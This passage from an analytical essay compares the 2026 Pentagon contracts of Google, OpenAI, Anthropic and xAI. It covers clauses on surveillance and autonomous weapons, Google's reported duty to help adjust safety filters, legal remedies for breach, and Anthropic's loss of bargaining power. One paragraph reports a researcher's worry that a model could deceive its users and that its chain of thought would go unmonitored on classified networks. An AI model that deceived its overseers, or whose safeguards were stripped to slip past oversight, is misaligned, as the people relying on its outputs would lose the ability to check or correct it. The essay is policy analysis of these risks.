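That promise followed staff protests over Project Maven, under which Google was analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The project has since grown into the targeting programme that uses Grok. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). AP reported that Google published its new principles in June, days after confirming that it would not renew the contract.

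In *AI at Google: our principles*, Google ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help someone injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

Even under this pledge, Google could have argued that the 2026 deal with the Pentagon was allowed, because injuring people isn't the principal purpose of a general language model. But the pledge also covered a technology's "implementation", so that argument is weaker once someone builds the model into a targeting system.

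Google dropped both prohibitions in February 2025. *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, says the company will assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles already applied that test to technologies likely to cause overall harm, but they ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance regardless of the benefits. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post and later said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist at the lab until June 2026, replies in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that this can't be true. He is right, because a promise to weigh each case doesn't commit the company to refusing any of them.

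The revised principles also promise "appropriate human oversight", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The same phrase later appeared in the reported Pentagon contract.

Google's military business grew first on unclassified networks. When Gemini launched on GenAI.mil in December 2025, Google Cloud (2025) said it would be available to 3 million military and civilian staff. Most of the uses Google Cloud listed were office tasks, such as summarising policy handbooks, but one was risk assessments for operational planning. In March 2026 the company added a tool that lets staff build their own AI agents (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). By April more than 1.3 million people were using the platform, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

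### What Google has confirmed

Google confirms that it amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified work. The two sides signed on 27 April, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that the deal provides API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to the model.

The evidence that Google accepted all lawful uses is also good. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a source who confirmed it, and GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* attributes similar wording to people with knowledge of the deal. The Pentagon's 1 May announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use", which is consistent with these reports.

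The evidence for the remaining terms is weaker. The wording on surveillance and weapons, the lack of a veto and the duty to adjust filters all come from The Information, a technology news site whose report relied on one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Turner criticised the same terms publicly, but he probably learned of them from the press. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google never announced the deal internally and that he heard about it from a group on the messaging app Signal.

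Still, the reported wording on surveillance and weapons is probably accurate. The Information described very similar language during the talks, and Google's public statement closely resembles it. A spokesperson said the company still supports a "consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight".

In that statement, Google described how people ought to use AI. It didn't claim that the contract forbids anything, and it didn't mention the veto or the filters. Axios took the statement to mean that Google has the same red lines as OpenAI, but Google didn't say it would refuse anything.

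### "Not intended for" and "should not"

eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a reported clause in which the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used" for "domestic mass surveillance or ...".

"Not intended for" describes the product's purpose without committing the customer to anything. If a manufacturer says a ladder isn't intended as a bridge, a customer who uses it as one has ignored advice but broken no promise. Such wording mostly protects the seller. If a weapon that relied on Gemini killed the wrong people, Google could say it had never offered Gemini for that purpose.

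"Should not" is closer to a rule, but lawyers who want to create a duty normally write "shall not" or "will not". OpenAI's clauses are conditional, but they do state things that the Pentagon may not do. If the Pentagon broke one of them, OpenAI could claim a breach of contract and perhaps stop supplying the model. Google probably could not claim a breach if the Pentagon did something it merely "should not" do.

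Charlie Bullock of LawAI made a similar comparison in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). He said OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's lacks even that. He cautioned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

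Google could reply that the parties "agree" to this sentence and that courts try to give agreed words some effect. A judge might use the sentence to interpret an ambiguous term elsewhere in the contract. But Google would have a hard time turning "should not" into a ban when the same contract allows any lawful purpose and denies it a veto.

### What counts as appropriate oversight

The clause advises against autonomous weapons only if they lack appropriate oversight and control, and no definition of "appropriate" is publicly known. Directive 3000.09 also applies the word to human judgment, so the Pentagon could say that any weapon it has approved under the directive already has appropriate oversight. "Control" suggests that someone must be able to intervene as well as watch, but "appropriate" qualifies "control" too.

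Google proposed this language, including the word "appropriate", according to The Information. It may have adapted the phrase from its 2025 principles. Google decides how much oversight is appropriate for its own work under those principles, but the Pentagon decides under the contract. The Pentagon had also offered Anthropic a promise of "appropriate human oversight" in February.

Google's clause is better than OpenAI's wording on weapons in two respects. It explicitly covers target selection, so it applies to a model that picks targets from a data centre while another system fires, a case that OpenAI's word "direct" may miss. It also doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control. If Google had obtained "shall not" instead of "should not", its limit on weapons might have been stronger than OpenAI's.

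The surveillance half is more confusing because it is unclear whether the words about oversight apply to it. American courts sometimes apply a phrase at the end of a list only to the nearest item and sometimes to every item. If the phrase covers only the nearest item, the Pentagon should not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance, even with oversight. If it covers every item, the Pentagon may do so with appropriate human oversight. Google's public statement has the same ambiguity. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) interpreted it the second way and remarked that some might object to such uses "oversight or not".

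The second reading would leave very little of the surveillance limit. Human oversight of a weapon is useful because a person can stop a mistaken attack, but the person overseeing surveillance is usually the one who wants the information. If an analyst asks for profiles of everyone who attended a protest, checks them carefully and sends them to a superior, the government has still profiled the protesters, even though people oversaw every step. Court oversight would be a real protection, but the quoted words don't require it.

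Unlike OpenAI's amendment, the clause also doesn't mention commercially acquired data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks ended. Even if the clause were binding, the two sides might disagree about whether it covered that data.

### The veto and the filters

The contract reportedly gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as eWeek quotes it. Anthropic might have accepted a narrow reading of this clause alongside its two exceptions, since Amodei also wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Google has no binding exceptions, so the Pentagon could call its objection to a particular use an attempted veto.

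The word "lawful" leaves Google free, in theory, to object to an illegal operation. But Google would first have to find out about the operation and then challenge the Pentagon lawyers who had presumably approved it.

The Pentagon had a particular reason to want this sentence from Google. Turner quotes a March New York Times report in which people familiar with the talks said some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven after employees protested. Some feared it might withdraw again. The reported terms don't mention renewal, so Google may still be able to let this contract lapse as it did the Maven one, but it has given up the right to interfere with lawful operations while the contract runs.

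No outlet has quoted the wording of the term on safety filters. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* reports that Google must help modify its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Bullock reads this as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. He may be right, but "modify" could also mean something milder, such as loosening a filter that blocks questions about explosives, a change any army would need.

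It is unclear whether Google may refuse a request from the Pentagon. If it can't, Google would have to switch off a filter against profiling Americans whenever the Pentagon asked. It is also unclear whether the term covers refusals that Google trained into the model, which are harder to change than a separate filter. Turner cites reporting that Google had already removed some of these restrictions for the Pentagon's unclassified work.

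Google probably can't monitor how the Pentagon uses its models. On air-gapped networks, it cannot see the Pentagon's requests or the model's answers, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google's managers reassured staff that the deal was only for API access, but Turner considers this misleading. With an ordinary API, requests go to the provider, which can check them for misuse. He guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's own isolated system. Google told Reuters that the access includes models "on Google infrastructure", as Engadget reported, but that could still mean servers that Google supplies and its staff aren't allowed to inspect.

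Turner also worries about deception by the model itself, apart from any misuse by the Pentagon. Developers can look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem, but he expects that, by default, nobody with the right training will do this on the classified network.

### Leaving the drone-swarm contest

Google has turned down some military work. On 11 February it withdrew from the Pentagon's $100 million contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been successful. Internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing".

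In UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's article, a spokesperson explained the withdrawal by saying that Google wanted to focus on projects "where our models are most effective". The spokesperson didn't answer questions about the review. Several employees who had worked on the proposal were disappointed.

Both explanations could be true, since Google may have had ethical doubts about the project and also preferred to use its engineers elsewhere. The reports don't give the review's conclusion, but The Next Web infers that the reviewers could not approve technology designed to command drone swarms. That is plausible, because later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Turner, who is otherwise scathing about Google's leaders, takes the withdrawal as evidence that the company's ethics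 review can sometimes stop a project.

However, the withdrawal is poor evidence about Google's contract terms. Anthropic applied to the same contest, having judged that its proposal was consistent with its red lines, but wasn't selected. Two months after withdrawing, Google accepted contract terms that Anthropic had refused.

### Selling access and building weapons

Google defends the April agreement by distinguishing between supplying a general product and making something for the military. It told Bloomberg that it was providing access to its models, which stops short of developing custom ones for the Pentagon. Its 2018 principles had already listed the difference between general-purpose tools and custom solutions as something to consider, and the 2025 post made much the same distinction.

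The argument has some merit. Most people would blame a gunmaker for a shooting before they blamed the steel mill. Similarly, a company that builds a controller for drone swarms knows its purpose and works to make it better at that job, while a company that sells the same model to millions of customers contributes less to any one use.

Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, which means adapting its product to the customer's needs rather than just supplying a standard one. Its July 2025 agreement goes further. The Intercept found that Google and the other three companies promised the Pentagon prototypes for uses that included "warfighting". Google's statement about bespoke models doesn't rule out that kind of work.

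A general model can also do many of the same jobs as a specialised one. If another contractor used Gemini to turn a commander's spoken words into instructions for a drone swarm, Google's ethics reviewers might never find out. Turner points out that this undermines the company's own test, because Google can't weigh the benefits of a use against its risks without knowing what the use is.

Selling a general model may even be riskier in one respect. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan saw "huge risks" because Google hadn't specifically trained or evaluated its models for surveillance and weapons. Amodei said much the same about Claude. Testing under the Pentagon's rules would catch some problems, but only if the system counted as a weapon. The researcher thought current models were too large and slow to run on a drone, and worried more that the agreement would set a precedent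 for better models.

The distinction therefore applies to what Google's own engineers will build and doesn't limit what the Pentagon can do with Gemini once it has access.

### The employees' letter

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject the deal. They included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation, The Next Web reported.

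In the letter, employees asked Google to refuse all classified work. This went much further than Anthropic's demand, since Anthropic had been working on classified networks for almost two years. The employees argued that such work is "by definition opaque" and that refusing it was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with the harms they feared. They were right that only refusal could guarantee this, because a customer can secretly break even a binding promise, but a binding promise would still have given them more than the contract did.

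Turner signed the letter although he disagreed with the limits it set. His own 25-page proposal would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. It would also have had a review body inside Google advise on contracts, and required the company to tell its AI staff each year if it had overruled that body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, who, Turner says, never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, and thinks Google should then have walked away.

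Google signed the agreement anyway. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (The Verge Today, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the decision in a memo to staff, arguing that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the closest the company had come to answering employees was a memo on responsible AI that didn't explicitly acknowledge the agreement, and that many colleagues still didn't know about it.

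By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 on the Maven petition. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said layoffs had weakened tech workers' influence. She also said Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The Maven contract was also easier to give up, since it was worth only a few million dollars.

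Google is not known to have changed the terms since May, but more people have left. Turner and René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, both resigned in June. Mayrhofer said that management had "lost its moral compass", which became the headline of *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left by early August. Turner had hoped that Dean would threaten to quit over the deal, but acknowledges that nothing public connects Dean's departure to it. In October, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) described two researchers' departures and cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave.

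## How the four sets of terms handle the same requests

The four companies' terms are easier to compare when each company faces the same request. The three requests below are fictional:

- Profiles: An office in a military command holds a year of phone location records that it bought from a data broker. It asks the model to work out who owns each phone in an American city and to write a profile of every owner, including where they work, where they worship and which political meetings they attend.
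- Drones: A model on a server picks out vehicles in drone footage and sends their positions to armed drones, which fire without further approval. Senior officials have approved the system under Directive 3000.09.
- Refusals: The Pentagon complains that the model turns down lawful work, and asks the company to make it refuse less often.

These requests are all plausible. Maven, the targeting programme, already draws on phone locations and social media analysis, according to Toh and Ayoub (2026) in *The Business of Military AI*. They also describe heavy Pentagon spending on drones that can keep striking targets after losing contact with their operators. The request about refusals resembles the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI.

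The table's entries for Anthropic are based on an assumed contract with the two exceptions the company demanded in February and the technical controls that Claude Gov had. "Unknown" means that no published text, released document or press report gives an answer.

| Request and question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles: does the known text forbid them? | Yes | Probably, if the March wording is in force | No binding ban, only "should not" | No known ban |
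| Profiles: could the technical layer stop them? | Perhaps, through refusals; sources disagree on whether its classifiers could block requests | Perhaps, through refusals or classifiers; no public evidence | Unknown; Google must reportedly adjust filters on request | Unknown |
| Profiles: who decides whether they are lawful? | The Pentagon, but the ban covers lawful profiling too | The Pentagon; lawyers disagree on whether the ban covers lawful profiling | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
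| Profiles: what can the company do afterwards? | Claim a breach; other rights would depend on the contract | Claim a breach or, by its own account, terminate; procedure unknown | Probably can't claim a breach; right to terminate unknown | Object if the profiling was illegal; other rights unknown |
| Drones: does the known text forbid them? | Yes | No, if Pentagon policy allows the approved system | No binding ban, and "should not" applies only without "appropriate" oversight | No known ban |
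| Drones: could the technical layer stop them? | Perhaps, but the model may not know where its answers go | Perhaps, with the same difficulty; the cloud limit doesn't help | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drones: who decides whether they are lawful? | The Pentagon, but the ban covers lawful weapons too | The Pentagon, which also writes the policy | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | The Pentagon |
| Drones: what can the company do afterwards? | Claim a breach; other rights would depend on the contract | Little, unless the Pentagon broke the law or its own policy | Probably can't claim a breach; right to terminate unknown | Object if the use was illegal; other rights unknown |
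| Refusals: does the known text forbid the request? | No, but the two exceptions justify some refusals | No, but OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards | No, and Google must reportedly help | No known limit |
| Refusals: could the technical layer stop the change? | Anthropic controls the training | OpenAI controls the training and, by its own account, the classifiers | Google controls the training but has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters | xAI controls the training |
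| Refusals: who decides whether the refused work was lawful? | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Refusals: what can the company do afterwards? | Decline, and risk losing the contract | Decline, by its own account | Unknown whether it may decline | Unknown |

### Where the answers differ most

Anthropic was trying to rule out such profiles when its talks with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI's March wording should forbid them too, since the office is deliberately using bought data to profile Americans. OpenAI would find it harder to show a violation if the office split the work into thousands of single searches, or described it as a search for a foreign network that happened to turn up Americans. Google and xAI are not known to have any binding promise that the office would break by compiling the profiles.

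OpenAI's text would be stricter than Anthropic's if the office wanted to profile a single American, because OpenAI's clause doesn't mention "mass" surveillance. It would also be stricter if the office belonged to the NSA, provided the contract contains the announced exclusion.

OpenAI's red line would forbid the drone system, but its contract doesn't, because the system complies with Pentagon policy. If officials had skipped the approval, OpenAI could claim a breach. The Pentagon can therefore make the system permissible under OpenAI's contract by completing its own review. That review would make no difference under Anthropic's terms, but it could count as the "appropriate" oversight in Google's text.

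Anthropic's restriction has a weakness too. It keeps a person in the loop but doesn't guarantee that the person has time to think. If an officer had to tap a screen to approve each target, all four companies' known terms would allow the system, because a person makes the final decision. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to defer to a machine's recommendations, and an officer who receives a new target every ten seconds has little choice but to defer.

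The Pentagon could build the profiles or run the drones on a classified network without telling the developer, but it probably can't retrain the model to refuse less without the developer's help. A right to say no is therefore most useful for this last request, and OpenAI and Google appear to have opposite terms on it. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, while Google must reportedly "assist in adjusting" its safety settings and filters. 9to5Google quotes that phrase, but it may come from The Information's article rather than the contract.

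Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to terms similar to Google's. The terms are similar in permitting lawful uses, but if OpenAI's account is correct, its control over its safeguards differs from Google's.

OpenAI's discretion may be less secure than it sounds. Tillipman says it is unresolved which provision prevails if the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" permits. She thinks Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would favor "any lawful use", because in it he told the department to use models free from usage constraints. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing analyses because of a contractor's own policies.

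Altman told employees that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This is a rival's guess and doesn't show what xAI's contract requires.

### What a company can do about a breach

If OpenAI finds out that the Pentagon has built the profiles with its model, the only remedy it names is termination, which it says would be available "as with any contract". That comparison is misleading for an ordinary federal contract. The government can end such a contract at any time for its own convenience, but the company normally has to keep working. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that the basic disputes clause requires the contractor to continue while the two sides resolve their disagreement. A serious enough breach by the government can release a contractor, but a company that stops work and then loses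 the dispute has itself broken the contract.

Termination also comes too late to prevent the misuse, and sometimes it may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was available.

A company with an ordinary contract can also bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. The claim goes first to the contracting officer, and the company can then appeal to a board or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The usual remedy is money, which suits a dispute over an unpaid bill but not one over surveillance. The people harmed are the city's residents, and OpenAI would struggle to show that their profiles had cost it anything.

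An injunction, a court order to stop, would end the profiling itself. But courts seldom use injunctions to enforce government contracts, and a judge would have to weigh the military's needs. In April a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war. The same argument would be stronger against a company trying to stop the military from using a model during an operation.

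Anthropic has done better when challenging the government's reasons for punishing it. A California judge ruled for the company in August and called its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). But that case concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, not whether the government had used a model in breach of contract.

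The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the company planned to challenge that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit. In September a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Any supplier that enforces a limit now risks losing all its Pentagon business.

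### How the type of contract changes the answer

These remedies would differ under an "other transaction", the type of agreement the Pentagon used for all four companies' 2025 awards. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* and the contract database HigherGov identify OpenAI's and Google's awards as other transactions. OpenAI's classified terms amend its award, and Google's probably do too. The form of xAI's classified agreement is unknown.

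Other transactions are not subject to the Contract Disputes Act, so there is "no statutory process" for settling disagreements, according to the Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023). The two sides may agree on a procedure, such as taking the matter to more senior people before going to court, but they don't have to. They must also negotiate when each may terminate the agreement. The guide gives two examples of why a company might want that right: the technology no longer justifies the investment, or the government is too slow to act. A company that wanted to be able to leave because of misuse would need to make sure the agreement allowed it.

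The parties to an other transaction can also agree that the government may change terms without the company's consent. If OpenAI's contract allowed this for its surveillance limit, the Pentagon could rewrite the limit, and OpenAI might be entitled only to compensation. But OpenAI could also have won a right to suspend the model as soon as it suspected a breach, which would protect it much better than the ordinary rules. An other transaction can give a company more protection than a standard contract, but only if its negotiators ask for it, and OpenAI negotiated its original deal in about three days.

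Even a company with good terms might have trouble finding a court to enforce them. McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, calls disputes over how the parties perform these agreements a "jurisdictional black hole". She proposes requiring a clause that entitles the company to money, so that the Court of Federal Claims can hear the case. This would help an unpaid company, but it wouldn't stop the profiling.

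The rules may change again once a prototype is finished. According to the Department of Defense, the Contract Disputes Act applies if the Pentagon then buys the product under an ordinary procurement contract. The company would gain a legal process for its complaints, but would usually have to keep supplying the model in the meantime.

A company's rights also change when it supplies its model through another contractor. Much of the military's use of Claude ran through Palantir, and Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the two companies may govern that use. Anthropic could then hold Palantir to its terms but might have no contract claim against the Pentagon. Anthropic might be no worse off, because a judge can more readily order a private company to stop than order the armed forces to, though the Pentagon would surely object.

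### Why secrecy makes a breach hard to prove

A company can't use any of these remedies unless it knows about the breach. On an air-gapped network, it would probably hear about the profiles only through a leak or from an employee with a security clearance, who might not be allowed to pass the information on.

Outsiders know even less. Toh and Ayoub report that the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, and that Pentagon bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending. In her July letter, Warren had to ask Hegseth whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She also asked whether OpenAI's terms were the same on 1 May as on 28 February.

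Congress can do more than send a letter. According to the Department of Defense, prototype agreements that pay more than $5 million must give the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, access to records. Auditors might therefore be able to read the terms and check how the Pentagon applies them, but the records may not include what users asked the model to do.

Proving a breach in court would be harder still. The government can withhold evidence that would reveal state secrets, and the case may end if a judge can't decide it without that evidence. The Supreme Court left both sides without a remedy for this reason in a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft. OpenAI's best evidence about the profiles would be the requests and the model's answers, which would all be classified.

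### Tillipman's case against regulation by contract

Tillipman thinks these problems arise because procurement is the wrong tool for regulation. She calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". Congress debates statutes in public and they apply to everyone, whereas a contract binds only the parties that signed it. Those parties can change it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did with the surveillance limit, and in this case the public can't read most of the terms.

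In her view, enforcement depends less on the terms than on the technical controls the company still has once its model is inside a government system. She considers contracts "structurally insufficient" for governing domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight, and wants Congress and the courts to settle these issues.

She also thinks the administration is making the problem worse. It is removing procurement rules that statute doesn't require, so the parties have to settle more in each deal. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, adds that officials are gaining wider power to waive requirements while retirements, buyouts and job cuts reduce the staff who would have to use that power carefully.

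An essay in Tech Policy Press reaches a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. Tillipman worries that a company's limits won't work, whereas this author would object even if they did. The author finds the prospect of AI surveillance by the Trump administration "harrowing" and accepts that Anthropic may legally set terms for its services, but argues that the people and their elected representatives, not a company's leaders, should decide what the military may do with a critical technology.

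Both arguments are good reasons for Congress to legislate, but no statute bans the drones, and none clearly bans the profiles. Other rules still apply, including the Fourth Amendment and the Pentagon's testing requirements, but only a contract could currently forbid both uses outright. Axios noted in April that contractual limits may have loopholes unless Congress passes new laws. The former CIA lawyer inrearkansas responds to such loopholes by proposing better red lines for the contracts, which seems sensible while no statute exists.

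Procurement could be a good way to govern military AI. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* calls it a powerful instrument because a government has to define uses, quality standards and legal requirements each time it buys a system, which gives companies a commercial reason to meet them. But this depends on the government asking for limits, and Hegseth has ordered officials to do the opposite.

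Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful safeguard on paper, because it could prevent a forbidden use instead of leaving the company to complain afterwards. The contract supports this safeguard too, since its March clause is OpenAI's best justification for a filter against profiling Americans.

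## What rivals' agreements did to Anthropic's bargaining position

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it couldn't stop other companies from accepting them. A restriction in one supplier's contract limits the military only while no other company sells an adequate substitute without that restriction. Once one does, the Pentagon can switch suppliers and go ahead with the restricted use.

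Whether a substitute is adequate depends on how good it is and how hard it is to install. A customer that dislikes a restriction will still accept it if switching would be worse. A company that is well ahead of its rivals, and whose model is built into the customer's software, can therefore be the only one to insist on a restriction for some time. It loses that power as rivals sign agreements without the restriction, their models improve, and engineers move the customer's software to those models.

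### The odds that three rivals all hold

A shared restriction is fragile because it depends on every company insisting on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three rivals each have a 0.8 probability of insisting on Anthropic's restriction and that they decide independently. The probability that all three insist is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so there is almost an even chance that at least one will sign without the restriction. With eight such rivals, the probability that all of them insist falls to about 0.17.

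Real companies don't decide independently. If each holds with a probability of 0.8 but their decisions can be connected in any way, the probability that all three hold could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if they always make the same choice, which is what an agreement on common terms would try to achieve. It is 0.4 if no two ever give way together, because their three 0.2 chances of giving way then add up to 0.6. That could happen if the first company to sign won all the business and left the others no reason to follow.

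The opposite pattern, in which one signature leads to more, seems closer to what happened in 2026. Suppose the companies decide one after another, and each has a 0.8 probability of holding out if nobody has signed yet, but only 0.4 if somebody has. The probability that all three hold out is still 0.51, because the lower figure applies only after a first signature. But the probability that all three sign rises ninefold, from 0.008 to 0.072. This matters if the first company to sign has a weak model, because the Pentagon then needs a second or third company to sign.

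The Pentagon can also pressure all the companies at once. One official acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. If that pressure cut each company's probability of holding out from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that all three would hold out would drop to about 0.13.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, but xAI's chance of holding out was probably never near 0.8, given Musk's contempt for his rivals' approach to safety. If xAI was certain to sign, there was no chance that all three would hold out. Anthropic's bargaining position would then have depended on whether Grok was good enough to replace Claude and, if it wasn't, on whether OpenAI and Google would both hold out.

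### From "just behind" to replaced

In mid-February Anthropic's bargaining position looked strong. A senior official conceded to Axios that the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day after a defence official confirmed xAI's agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded an Anthropic executive's account of the meeting, which the government didn't dispute. According to that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them.

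Hegseth's claim was partly a bluff. Of the three rivals, only xAI had signed an agreement for classified work, and officials had doubts about Grok. Hegseth would have had little reason to threaten to compel Anthropic to supply Claude if he had already had a good replacement. By the deadline three days later, his claim was closer to the truth because the Pentagon had the framework of a deal with OpenAI.

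The Pentagon was still interested in Claude after xAI and OpenAI had both signed. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Emil Michael sent Amodei revised contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. The U.S. District Court found it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing the company. The quoted parts of the email don't show which side had made concessions, so they are not evidence that Anthropic would have kept both exceptions.

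The Pentagon still needed Claude because its forces were using it in the war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to start the transition. Scientific American explained that engineers have to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement must pass security reviews before it reaches a classified system. An expert named Kahn told the magazine that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Models also tend to fail in different ways, so people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes had to learn to spot its successor's.

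Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. By 10 September about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to a Korean summary by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. Later in October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

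The Pentagon therefore had a second supplier under contract within hours of the break, but it needed about seven months before it could do without Claude. Anthropic kept some bargaining power during that time, but it shrank each month.

It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both". But he had led the talks with Anthropic, so he had good reason to praise its successors, and Sankar had good reason to reassure Palantir's largest customers. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home, but mostly blamed GenAI.mil's missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than its models. None of these remarks is a proper test. Still, the other models could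 weaken Anthropic's bargaining position without being better than Claude, as long as they were good enough for the Pentagon to leave.

### More suppliers, and one model without a substitute

By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar terms, Nolan reported, and the Pentagon's 1 May announcement named eight companies in all. That total slightly overstates the choice of leading models, since Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Microsoft and Amazon are better known for running other developers' models in their clouds than for their own. But the agreements with Microsoft and Amazon still matter, because a customer can switch models more easily when its cloud provider offers several.

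Each agreement also made the next one easier to defend. Google could tell its critics that it was not the only company to accept "any lawful purpose", and that refusing might bring serious legal and business risks. Google signed after Anthropic's talks collapsed, so its agreement can't have caused the break. But the agreement made a return to the old terms less likely, because the Pentagon was no longer limited to Claude, ChatGPT and Grok.

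Anthropic regained some influence when it had a product others couldn't match. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Within weeks Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

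This is what the substitution argument predicts. But defensive cybersecurity involves neither of Anthropic's two restrictions, so the government could use Mythos without conceding anything. The episode shows that the government will deal with a company it has blacklisted when it wants something badly enough, but not that it would accept the company's restrictions.

### Whether the Pentagon would have broken with Anthropic anyway

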